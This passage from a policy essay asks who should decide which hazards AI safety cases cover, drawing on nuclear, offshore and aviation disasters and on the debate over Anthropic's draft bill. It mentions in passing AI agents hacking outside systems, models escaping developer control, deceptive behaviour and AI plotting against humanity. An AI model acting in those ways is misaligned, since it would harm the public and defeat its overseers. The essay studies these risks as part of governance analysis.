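Colorado had a better opportunity, because it already had a law to revise. In October 2025, for Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the state's AI Act. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The law concerned software that makes decisions about things like jobs and housing rather than frontier models, but the method would suit a hazard list well, because the control groups help to show whether the discussion changed people's minds. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports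 that a different group, which the governor asked to fix the law at about the same time, agreed on a new plan after five months. That group was made up of business, education and consumer-rights advocates. The randomly chosen citizens had no formal part in the decision.

AI companies have also sponsored public deliberation. Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum lets them hear considered public views on AI agents while they develop their products. This may improve the products, but each company can still choose which worries to act on. For an assembly to influence a mandatory list of hazards, the body that controls the list would have to commission the assembly and promise to respond publicly.

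### Headlines and secrets

Critics worry that the public's attention follows the news, so a list of hazards based on polls might change with the headlines. It might also change with the party in power. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans. The wording of the question also matters. Roser points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) that many people choose a middle answer when offered one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. Still, negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys he compared. This consistency suggests that polls can capture the general mood, but it doesn't show which hazards a regulator should list.

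An assembly answers this objection better than another poll would. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the old idea of "rational ignorance": a person whose opinion will hardly affect the result has little reason to study the question. A member of a 40-person assembly has much more reason to study it, and several days to do so. Excluding the public also wouldn't keep headlines from influencing the list of hazards, because legislators follow the news too. Senators began negotiating a federal law after AI agents had hacked outside systems.

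Secrecy is a harder problem, because officials may know about a threat that they can't describe without helping an attacker. Usually, though, only the details need to be secret. The Illinois law names biological weapons without explaining how to make one. An assembly could likewise decide that developers must address biological weapons, while people with security clearance study the methods.

Occasionally the hazard type itself might be secret, perhaps because a model has found a kind of attack nobody had imagined. Citizens can't ask for safety cases to cover a hazard they aren't allowed to know about, so officials would need to be able to add it themselves and explain it privately to a committee of legislators until they could publish it. Public participation therefore can't be the only way to put a hazard on the list.

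### People who aren't in the room

The people who take part may not be those most at risk. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that ethnic minorities and other marginalised groups face especially serious risks to their rights from AI. A random draw can easily miss these groups. A simple lottery for 40 seats has about a 45% chance of choosing no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

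Relying on volunteers also introduces bias. In the Swiss survey, 44% of respondents had a degree, as did 49% of those willing to attend for four days. The weighted lottery overcorrected for this, and 38% of the assembly had a degree. It was less successful in correcting for politics. People on the right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly. Very few of the 40 members were unemployed, although job losses were one of their main subjects.

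Organisers can reserve extra seats for exposed groups or hold separate meetings with them. *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (CORDIS, 2026) describes an EU-funded project that aims to get assemblies to take account of how different disadvantages combine. However, reserved seats make an assembly less representative of the population, and somebody has to decide which groups are most exposed before the assembly has discussed it. A petition right avoids this difficulty because a small group needs good evidence rather than a majority. Small groups would probably need help preparing petitions, or organisations that already employ lawyers would submit most of them.

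People abroad have even less say. A model released in California can injure someone in Kenya who can't vote for a Californian legislator or serve in a Californian citizens' assembly. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to put citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI governance.

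A global assembly would represent far more of the people at risk than any national body does, but because it would be independent, no government would have to adopt its list. In the meantime, national regulators could take the more modest step of accepting petitions from abroad and using international surveys, such as the 37-country one that Lippert (2026) describes in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. The Kenyan still wouldn't have a vote, but a regulator in another country would at least have to explain why it had left her hazard off the list.

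## How nuclear, offshore and aviation regulators settled the question

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has already had to explain why it left a hazard off a list. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Californian campaign group, petitioned the NRC to make plants prepare for attackers as capable as those of 11 September 2001, including attackers in aircraft. The commission accepted parts of the petition but refused to add aircraft, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2009.

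The nuclear dispute resembles the one over AI more than most industrial history does. Officials wrote a list of types of deliberate attack, and companies had to prepare only for those types. Offshore oil and aviation divide the work of identifying hazards differently, and disasters in both industries have left detailed records of how people found or missed them.

### The attacks a nuclear plant must be ready for

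The commission's list, called the "design basis threat", describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. Each plant builds its security plan around this list.

Congress gave the commission great freedom to write the list. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it. The Ninth Circuit's judgment in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) recounts how the list grew. The commission wrote the first version in 1977 on its own initiative, covering only attackers with hand-held weapons and perhaps some inside information. In 1994 it added vehicle bombs, after an intruder had got into a nuclear plant and terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center. After September 2001 it strengthened the list again, this time through secret orders. The consumer group Public Citizen and a local organisation sued because the commission had skipped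 the proper procedure for changing a rule, and the commission agreed to follow a public procedure.

In 2005 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its list of threats and to "consider" 12 factors, including threats from water and air. The commission received 919 comments, according to its final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007). About 820 wanted it to consider physical barriers against aircraft, such as "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables standing some distance from the buildings. The final rule added bombs on boats, coordinated attacks by several groups, and cyberattacks (which one commenter had pressed for), but not attacks by aircraft.

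The commission explained that the list covered only attacks that a private security force could reasonably be expected to fight off. Stopping an airliner takes missiles or fighter jets, which belong to the military. The commission also pointed to tighter airline security and to a February 2002 order that required plants to plan for the effects of large fires and explosions, whatever caused them. It considered these measures sufficient without the shields.

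This reasoning treats two questions as one: whether an aircraft could cause a disaster, and whether the plant's guards could shoot it down. A passive barrier, such as a steel shield, works without guards firing at anything. But the court held that once the commission had excluded air attack from the list, it had no obligation to consider passive barriers in that rulemaking.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake with theft. Nobody expects a company to hold off a determined foreign intelligence service by itself, so a regulator might leave theft by governments off its list. Developers would then not have to examine easy precautions, such as keeping fewer copies of a model.

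Public Citizen and its allies argued that Congress had told the commission to deal with air attack. The court replied that an agency can consider a factor and still leave it out. An AI law that tells an agency to "consider" manipulation would probably let the agency leave it out too. The judges also accepted that relying on other parts of the government to deal with a danger is different from ignoring it. They were deciding only whether the commission's reasoning was plausible.

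Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on the aircraft question. The commission had cited its own secret engineering studies, which found that a crash was unlikely to damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas pointed out that every study in the public record found that some plants might not withstand a crash, and that the commission had ordered some of those studies itself. It hadn't rebutted or even mentioned them, and it hadn't let the judges see the secret studies in private. He also asked why barriers were essential against truck bombs but not worth considering against airliners.

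Thomas had a good point about the reasons, whatever the right answer on aircraft. The campaigners had used nearly every procedure that supporters of public participation recommend: a petition, a public consultation, an instruction from Congress and a lawsuit. They got a long written reply, but it rested on evidence that nobody outside the government could check.

### What happened to the rule on aircraft

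Nobody has attacked an American nuclear plant with an aircraft, so the decision remains untested. The later history shows more clearly how hazards are removed from a list.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) required applicants for new reactors, but not operators of existing ones, to assess what the impact of a large aircraft would do to their design. In April 2026, following an executive order on old energy regulations, the commission set the requirement to expire in April 2027 unless it is extended.

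Three private citizens, two state agencies and an academic organisation had raised serious objections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied in *The Sunset Rule* (2026) that it had never considered the 2009 requirement necessary for adequate protection, so for the most part it didn't need to decide whether protection would be adequate without it. It added that hijackings had become less likely and that other rules made plants plan for large fires and explosions. The objectors had already noted that those plans deal with the aftermath of a crash, while the 2009 requirement made engineers consider aircraft when designing the reactor. The commission agreed that the two rules had slightly different objectives, but went ahead.

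How a regulator first classifies a hazard can matter for decades. Because the commission treated aircraft as an optional extra in 2009, they were much easier to remove in 2026.

Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that plant owners fought the stronger rules because of their cost, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has undone many of them over the past decade under industry pressure. He isn't a neutral witness, since he directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned on nuclear security since before the 2001 attacks. The commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (June 2026) instead presents a new set of proposals as a way to concentrate on "credible risks" and reduce unnecessary burdens.

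Lyman's figures on mock attacks are harder to dismiss. By 1998, ground attack had been on the list for two decades, and the commission had tested the guards at 57 plants by sending in teams of pretend terrorists. At 27 of the plants, the teams simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. Lyman reports that the industry then pressed the commission to end the programme, which it did that summer.

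### Fukushima

Japan's regulators required nuclear plants to prepare for tsunamis. At its Fukushima Daiichi plant, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally planned for a wave of about 3 metres, the height of one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. TEPCO later raised the figure to about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a wave of roughly 14 metres over the site. The water flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

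The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, the first independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade". TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The regulator knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave it no specific instructions.

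In 2008 TEPCO calculated, using a government panel's assessment of earthquakes, that a wave of 15.7 metres was possible. The company treated the figure as uncertain and asked a civil engineering society to study it further. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. The inquiry thought a well-run company would have acted on a danger it couldn't rule out, without waiting for scientists to settle the details.

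Tsunamis were on the list, so the error lay in estimating their size. But the authorities had left off a long loss of all power. Official safety guidelines told operators that they didn't need to plan for one, because somebody would soon restore power. The inquiry found that in 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, told operators that the risk was small and then asked them to write the explanation of why they needn't consider it.

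This is an extreme case of regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry. A public body formally decided that long power cuts didn't need to be considered, but the companies that would have had to pay for batteries and extra generators supplied the reasons. An AI agency that develops its tests together with the companies it regulates could end up in the same position.

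The inquiry also found a connection with the American dispute. The NRC's order of February 2002 included measures for cooling a reactor after an explosion or fire had destroyed a large part of the plant. The inquiry concluded that the accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had passed those measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. American officials wrote the measures for terrorist attacks, but cooling a reactor without its normal equipment is much the same job after a tsunami. Preparing for a disaster's effects can therefore protect people against causes that nobody listed.

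Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. The new regulator requires plants to prepare for a long loss of power, larger tsunamis and the deliberate crash of a large aircraft. The United States had declined to add such a crash to its own list of hazards.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British sector of the North Sea. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. The fire then burst the large gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms, and gas from these pipelines fed the fire with far more fuel than Piper Alpha itself held. The disaster killed 167 people.

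Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, and the operator, Occidental, had been convicted over some of them. But Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought the inspection system focused too little on how the company managed safety, according to the energy secretary's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

Occidental hadn't looked properly for hazards either. The Press and Journal, an Aberdeen newspaper, reports a later speech in which Cullen said that managers had made no "systematic identification and assessment of potential hazards". They had received reports that a big fire would be almost impossible to fight, but rejected fireproofing the structure and installing shut-off valves on the seabed as impractical. They relied instead on emergency valves and sprinklers, which the first explosion wrecked. The government checked equipment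 against its rules, the company assumed its safeguards would work, and neither had a duty to ask what could destroy the whole platform.

Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case and that a regulator review it. He also specified some things every case had to show, including a temporary refuge where the crew could survive a major emergency and a way to get everybody off safely (Hansard, 1991). Operators were free to decide much else. Cullen also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

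The first safety case regulations took effect in May 1993. The current ones, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, define a "major accident" as any of these:

- a fire, explosion, loss of control of a well, or release of a dangerous substance that kills or seriously injures somebody, or could easily do so;
- major damage to the structure, or a loss of stability, with the same effect;
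- certain diving accidents, such as the failure of a life-support system;
- any other event arising from work that kills or seriously injures five or more people;
- a major environmental incident that results from a fire, structural failure or other event covered above, apart from the diving accidents.

The operator must show that it has identified "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident", assessed the risks and taken suitable measures. It must submit the safety case at least six months before production starts, unless the authorities allow less time, and it can't operate the platform until they accept the case.

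The offshore regime divides the power to decide which hazards a safety case must cover more carefully than any of the AI laws do. HSE consulted on the regulations and proposed them, and a minister made them law, so together they settled what kinds of harm count. The operator, which knows the platform, has to find everything that could cause that harm. The authorities can reject the case if the search wasn't good enough. The fourth item in the definition requires the operator to look for causes nobody has named.

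The general test still leaves things out. The definition originally covered only harm to people on or working with the installation. The 2015 regulations added harm to the environment, implementing a European directive that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Until then, other laws dealt with oil pollution, and an operator could write a complete safety case without considering whether an accident would ruin a coastline.

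Britain hasn't had another offshore accident on the scale of Piper Alpha, but the regulations don't deserve all the credit. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* quotes an estimate that operators would have spent £750 million on safety between the disaster and the end of 1990, more than two years before the regulations took effect. The operators' association had itself proposed formal safety assessments to the inquiry. Companies may have accepted such a demanding system mainly because 167 people had just died. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division at the time, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that industry and legislators often notice what is wrong with the rules only after a major accident.

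### Nimrod

A safety case can also fail completely. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and touched a very hot air duct. The duct was part of the original design, and engineers had added air-to-air refuelling in a hurry during the Falklands War of 1982. The combination had been dangerous for more than 20 years.

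The Ministry of Defence and the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to find this kind of danger. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE's engineers listed the risk of fire in the part of the aircraft where the disaster probably began, but made serious mistakes in assessing it. BAE presented the work as finished without making clear to the ministry that it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported sign-off without checking the work properly.

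Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and warn that AI safety cases could become the same kind of exercise. A developer whose previous five models caused no disaster may be tempted to assume the sixth is safe and write its safety case to confirm that.

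Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would look for danger rather than argue there was none. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, though some AI researchers now want to use both safety cases and risk cases.

The Nimrod's engineers had much the same open duty as offshore operators. The most obvious difference was that the ministry, which owned and flew the aircraft and paid for the safety case, also approved it, so no outside regulator was responsible for rejecting it if it was inadequate. In response to the review, the ministry set up a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. This comparison supports giving an independent body the power to reject a safety case, although two examples can't establish how much difference this makes.

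### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old Boeing airliner. Its larger engines made it handle differently in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push it down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

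Boeing's engineers had identified this hazard. Aircraft makers list the ways each function could fail and rate the severity of each failure, which determines how unlikely the failure has to be. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies only to "catastrophic" failures. For a "major" failure, which makes more work for the crew but shouldn't kill anybody, the limit is about one in 100,000.

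Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. That rating permitted a failure rate 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure, and it let Boeing rely on one sensor at a time. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that a more severe rating should have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. But according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests for the rating hadn't reproduced a sensor failure, which sets off several confusing alarms at once. During development, Boeing also increased the distance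 MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the same rating.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had set the severity classes and had the final say over whether the aircraft could fly. But like many aviation regulators, it lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve parts of the work on its behalf. In 2019, a review by ten aviation authorities found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, which went to different groups of officials.

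After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots, but despite the estimate it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating decisions about critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about human behaviour that those features rely on.

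AI developers make similar assumptions. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, for example, depend partly on staff answering urgent alerts, although training should stop automatically if nobody answers. A developer who rates a hazard as minor because a person will step in should have to show that people do so under realistic conditions.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who decided what to examine | What they left out or underrated | What followed |
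|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear security rule, 2007 | The NRC, after Congress gave it 12 factors to consider | Attack by aircraft | A court upheld the rule; no such attack has happened |
| Fukushima, before 2011 | Regulators named the hazards; TEPCO estimated the wave | Long power cuts; the height of a tsunami | Three meltdowns; a new regulator |
| Piper Alpha, before 1988 | Government wrote detailed rules; the operator made no systematic search | A fire fed by the gas pipelines | 167 deaths; compulsory safety cases |
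| British offshore rules, since 1993 | Ministers and HSE define a major accident; operators find the hazards; regulators accept or reject the case | Environmental harm, until 2015 | No accident as deadly as Piper Alpha |
| Nimrod, before 2006 | BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence | Fuel reaching a hot air duct | 14 deaths; a separate military regulator |
| Boeing 737 MAX, before 2018 | The FAA set the severity classes; Boeing rated MCAS | How dangerous a false activation would be | 346 deaths; limits on delegation |

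Someone had documented the risk of tsunamis, fuel fires and unwanted MCAS activations before they killed people or forced them from their homes. Engineers then misjudged how large or likely the danger was, so a better list of hazard types wouldn't have prevented those disasters. The clearest omissions from an official list are aircraft in the United States and long power cuts in Japan, and only the second omission has led to a disaster.

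The record gives less support than one might expect to the idea that choosing the list of hazards is the decisive step. A regulator could write an excellent list for AI and still approve a poor assessment of every hazard on it. But the Japanese example shows that a bad omission can do great harm and be easy to avoid, since adding long power cuts would have taken one sentence in a guideline.

The cases don't show that either companies or governments are reliably better at finding hazards. TEPCO calculated nearly the right wave height while its regulator waited, and Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did. Both companies had the information and didn't act on it. At Piper Alpha, the company hadn't done the analysis. The offshore system that followed is the most promising of these models for AI, because it uses the company's knowledge but doesn't leave the company to judge the result.

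### What carries over to AI

All of this evidence comes from a biased sample. Governments commission long inquiries into disasters, but rarely into hazards that engineers noticed and fixed. The cases can show how an arrangement fails, but not how often it fails.

The offshore definition also rests on experience, since fires, blowouts and diving accidents had all killed people before officials named them in the regulations. The American nuclear list grew in the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that its staff look at tactics that attackers have used, discussed or trained for, because people can imagine an unlimited number of others. Frontier AI has a few years of incidents and no accident like Piper Alpha. Waiting for one before naming a hazard would repeat TEPCO's mistake, so AI regulators will have to rely more on experiments and forecasts, and will probably list some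 hazards that never cause harm.

An offshore platform has a fixed location, a known crew and a known amount of gas. Engineers can inspect it pipe by pipe and have some hope of finding every hazard that could destroy it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this, because it doesn't know most of the model's uses. If an AI law copied the British offshore wording and required developers to show that they had identified all hazards that could cause a major accident, no developer could honestly claim to have done so. The offshore regulations do limit this requirement to what an operator could reasonably be expected to include at the time. Much more would depend on that limit in an AI law, and regulators and developers would probably spend years arguing over what was reasonable.

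Nobody intended most of these disasters, either. A terrorist or a hacker looks for the weakest safeguard, which a natural hazard such as a tsunami can't do. Only the nuclear security rule deals with people who intend harm, and the government had the intelligence reports on them, as it does on the weapons that a model might help to make.

A nuclear plant can at least put a fence between itself and its attackers, but an AI developer's potential attackers may be paying customers who use the model like everyone else until they misuse it. The mock attacks on nuclear plants are probably more useful to AI regulators than the wording of the threat list, because they showed how often guards failed against attacks that the owners had officially prepared for.

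## Whether developers' knowledge outweighs their conflict of interest

TEPCO knew more about the tsunami risk at Fukushima than its regulator did, and it would have had to pay for any extra protection. AI developers are in a similar position. Regulators need developers' knowledge to choose hazards sensibly, but developers save time and money when a safety case doesn't have to cover a hazard that is expensive to address.

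Hardly anyone disputes that developers know more about their systems than outsiders do, or that they have a conflict of interest. Supporters of developer control expect outsiders to miss hazards that only insiders can see. Critics expect insiders to omit the hazards that cost the most to examine. The disagreement is over whether a regulator can get developers' information without letting them make the decision. If it can, their expertise is a good reason to make them share what they know, but not to give them the final say.

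### Why leaving a hazard out can pay

Information asymmetry means that one side knows something important that the other doesn't, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing. It can combine with a conflict of interest, as in this invented example. A developer's engineers think a new model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm to strangers through a type of hazard that nobody has listed, so the expected harm is $100 million. Finding and fixing the problem would cost $10 million, plus $30 million in sales lost to the delay. The company expects lawsuits to make it pay for only a tenth of any damage.

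Spending $40 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm would leave society $60 million better off. But the company would avoid an expected bill of only $10 million, so it is $30 million better off if it ignores the hazard. The regulator can't step in because only the engineers know about the 2%.

A company can leave a hazard out of its safety case without lying. Engineers can rarely put a figure on a hazard until they run tests, and a company that never runs them has no results to hide. This makes an omission harder to catch than a bad assessment, which gives reviewers a document to criticise.

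Developers have reasons to look for hazards despite their conflict of interest. A disaster could ruin the company, and its staff would be in danger along with everyone else. But Boeing also stood to lose from a crash, and it still kept the lower severity rating for MCAS. Making a company pay for all the harm it causes would improve its incentives, although no company could afford to cover the damage from a pandemic.

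Regulatory capture can start from the same gap in knowledge. Officials who learn about hazards mainly from companies will tend to list the ones companies mention, even if nobody is corrupt. The list is also a convenient target for company influence, because a company that gets one heading removed avoids arguing about every later assessment under it.

People's careers can create conflicts of interest too. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the British AI minister in September 2026 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She objected that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, and called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA doesn't regulate AI, and the letter contains no evidence that Clifford influenced any hazard list.

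A developer may also gain from a list of hazards that is too long, because a large company can afford assessments that would bankrupt a small rival. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar" and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He blamed the company for state rules that he thought were damaging start-ups. Anthropic's later proposals don't fit the accusation very well, because they would spare most start-ups. Quartz (2026) reports that they would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Still, a regulator has reason to check the hazards a developer wants to add as well as the ones it leaves out.

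### What developers promise to look for

If developers are the best people to find new hazards, one would expect their policies to commit them to looking. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They work at SaferAI, which had rated such frameworks before. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every company on each, supporting all 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

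Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. Their frameworks concentrated on categories they had chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. This weakens the argument for developer control, which assumes that developers are especially good at finding hazards outsiders would miss.

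Stelling and colleagues based their scores on documents, but a company may search for new hazards without having promised to. They mostly recorded whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they took their standard from a risk management framework that one of them had helped write. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score of 34% may be out of date.

But a lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain the low scores very well. A company that copied the best of its rivals on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Governance includes ordinary precautions such as putting a senior executive in charge of risk and involving internal auditors. The median score for the first was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the second. Neither requires a breakthrough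 in AI research. Companies may have neglected these checks because they were inconvenient, or because young firms in a hurry neglect many things.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standard could give the rest an excuse to lower theirs. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them.

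### What former staff told MPs

When a company keeps quiet about a hazard, former employees may be the only people willing to describe it. On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons committee that later published *Guardrails for growth* heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

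Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that a former OpenAI researcher also told the committee about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. A regulator would want to know if people inside a company were discussing such estimates. But this was a second-hand account of one person's estimate, and the regulator would need to see the reasoning behind it before deciding what a safety case should cover.

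The witnesses listed in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) included Steven Adler, who had worried about OpenAI's changes to its hazard list in 2025, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Former staff have seen things that most outsiders haven't, though their knowledge dates from when they left. Adler now works on AI standards and Kokotajlo publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, so neither is a neutral observer. Three of the four company witnesses had "policy" in their job titles. This is normal for a parliamentary hearing, but it meant MPs heard mostly from former researchers and current lobbyists, and very little from the people now running the tests.

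The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had considered asking the companies whether they should decide for themselves which models need independent safety testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). It also planned to ask whether they would accept compulsory reporting of incidents such as deceptive behaviour. In November it named independent verification of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in British law. Whistleblowers can expose an omission, but a regulator can't base its plans on them, because each disclosure depends on somebody risking a career.

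### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's 2026 draft bill shows what rules one developer proposed for the whole industry. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which called for governments to require tests for catastrophic risks, external evaluators and regular disclosure. The company then turned some of these ideas into a confidential draft bill and sent it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October.

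TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how the government could stop a model. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't affect their independence. An evaluator who found a serious enough risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

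Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to meet the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 people or $1 billion) and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 lists different causes.

| Cause of harm | SB 53: developers must assess it | Anthropic's June proposals: rules should address it | Draft bill: a court could block a model over it |
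|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | On critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| AI that speeds up AI development | No | Yes | Not named |

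Chemical weapons are a surprising omission, because Anthropic tracks them under its scaling policy. The document it wrote to comply with SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. So the company was already assessing dangers that it didn't propose as grounds for blocking a model.

However, a power to block a model is different from a duty to assess a hazard. A legislature could reasonably require developers to assess ten hazards but let the government block a release over only three, since wrongly blocking a model usually does more damage than running an unnecessary test. The draft's three causes limit only the blocking power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, strongly criticizes the draft but credits it with ways of handling automated AI research, the hazard from the June proposals that the blocking power doesn't cover.

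The word "imminent" may matter more than the missing causes. The draft might cover the criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals and approves each step, because the reported cyberattack cause has no exception for human oversight. But a regulator examining a new model won't normally know who plans to misuse it, or when. The regulator may be able to show that the model makes such an attack much easier, but not that anyone is about to carry one out.

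Hashim also reports that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those states' hazard lists would then no longer apply, and whether developers had to assess nuclear weapons risks, for example, would depend on how Congress defined the risks that evaluators had to examine.

Critics objected most strongly to the arrangements for checking developers. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Anthropic proposed a better arrangement in its own June framework. According to The Decoder, it wanted evaluators to have no financial ties to developers and proposed a system for rating and assigning them so that a company couldn't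 pick the most lenient one. The draft apparently left this system out.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

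*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, and answers it point by point. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He said the thresholds came from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He also argued that the power to stop a model needs protection against abuse, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard but act quickly in an emergency.

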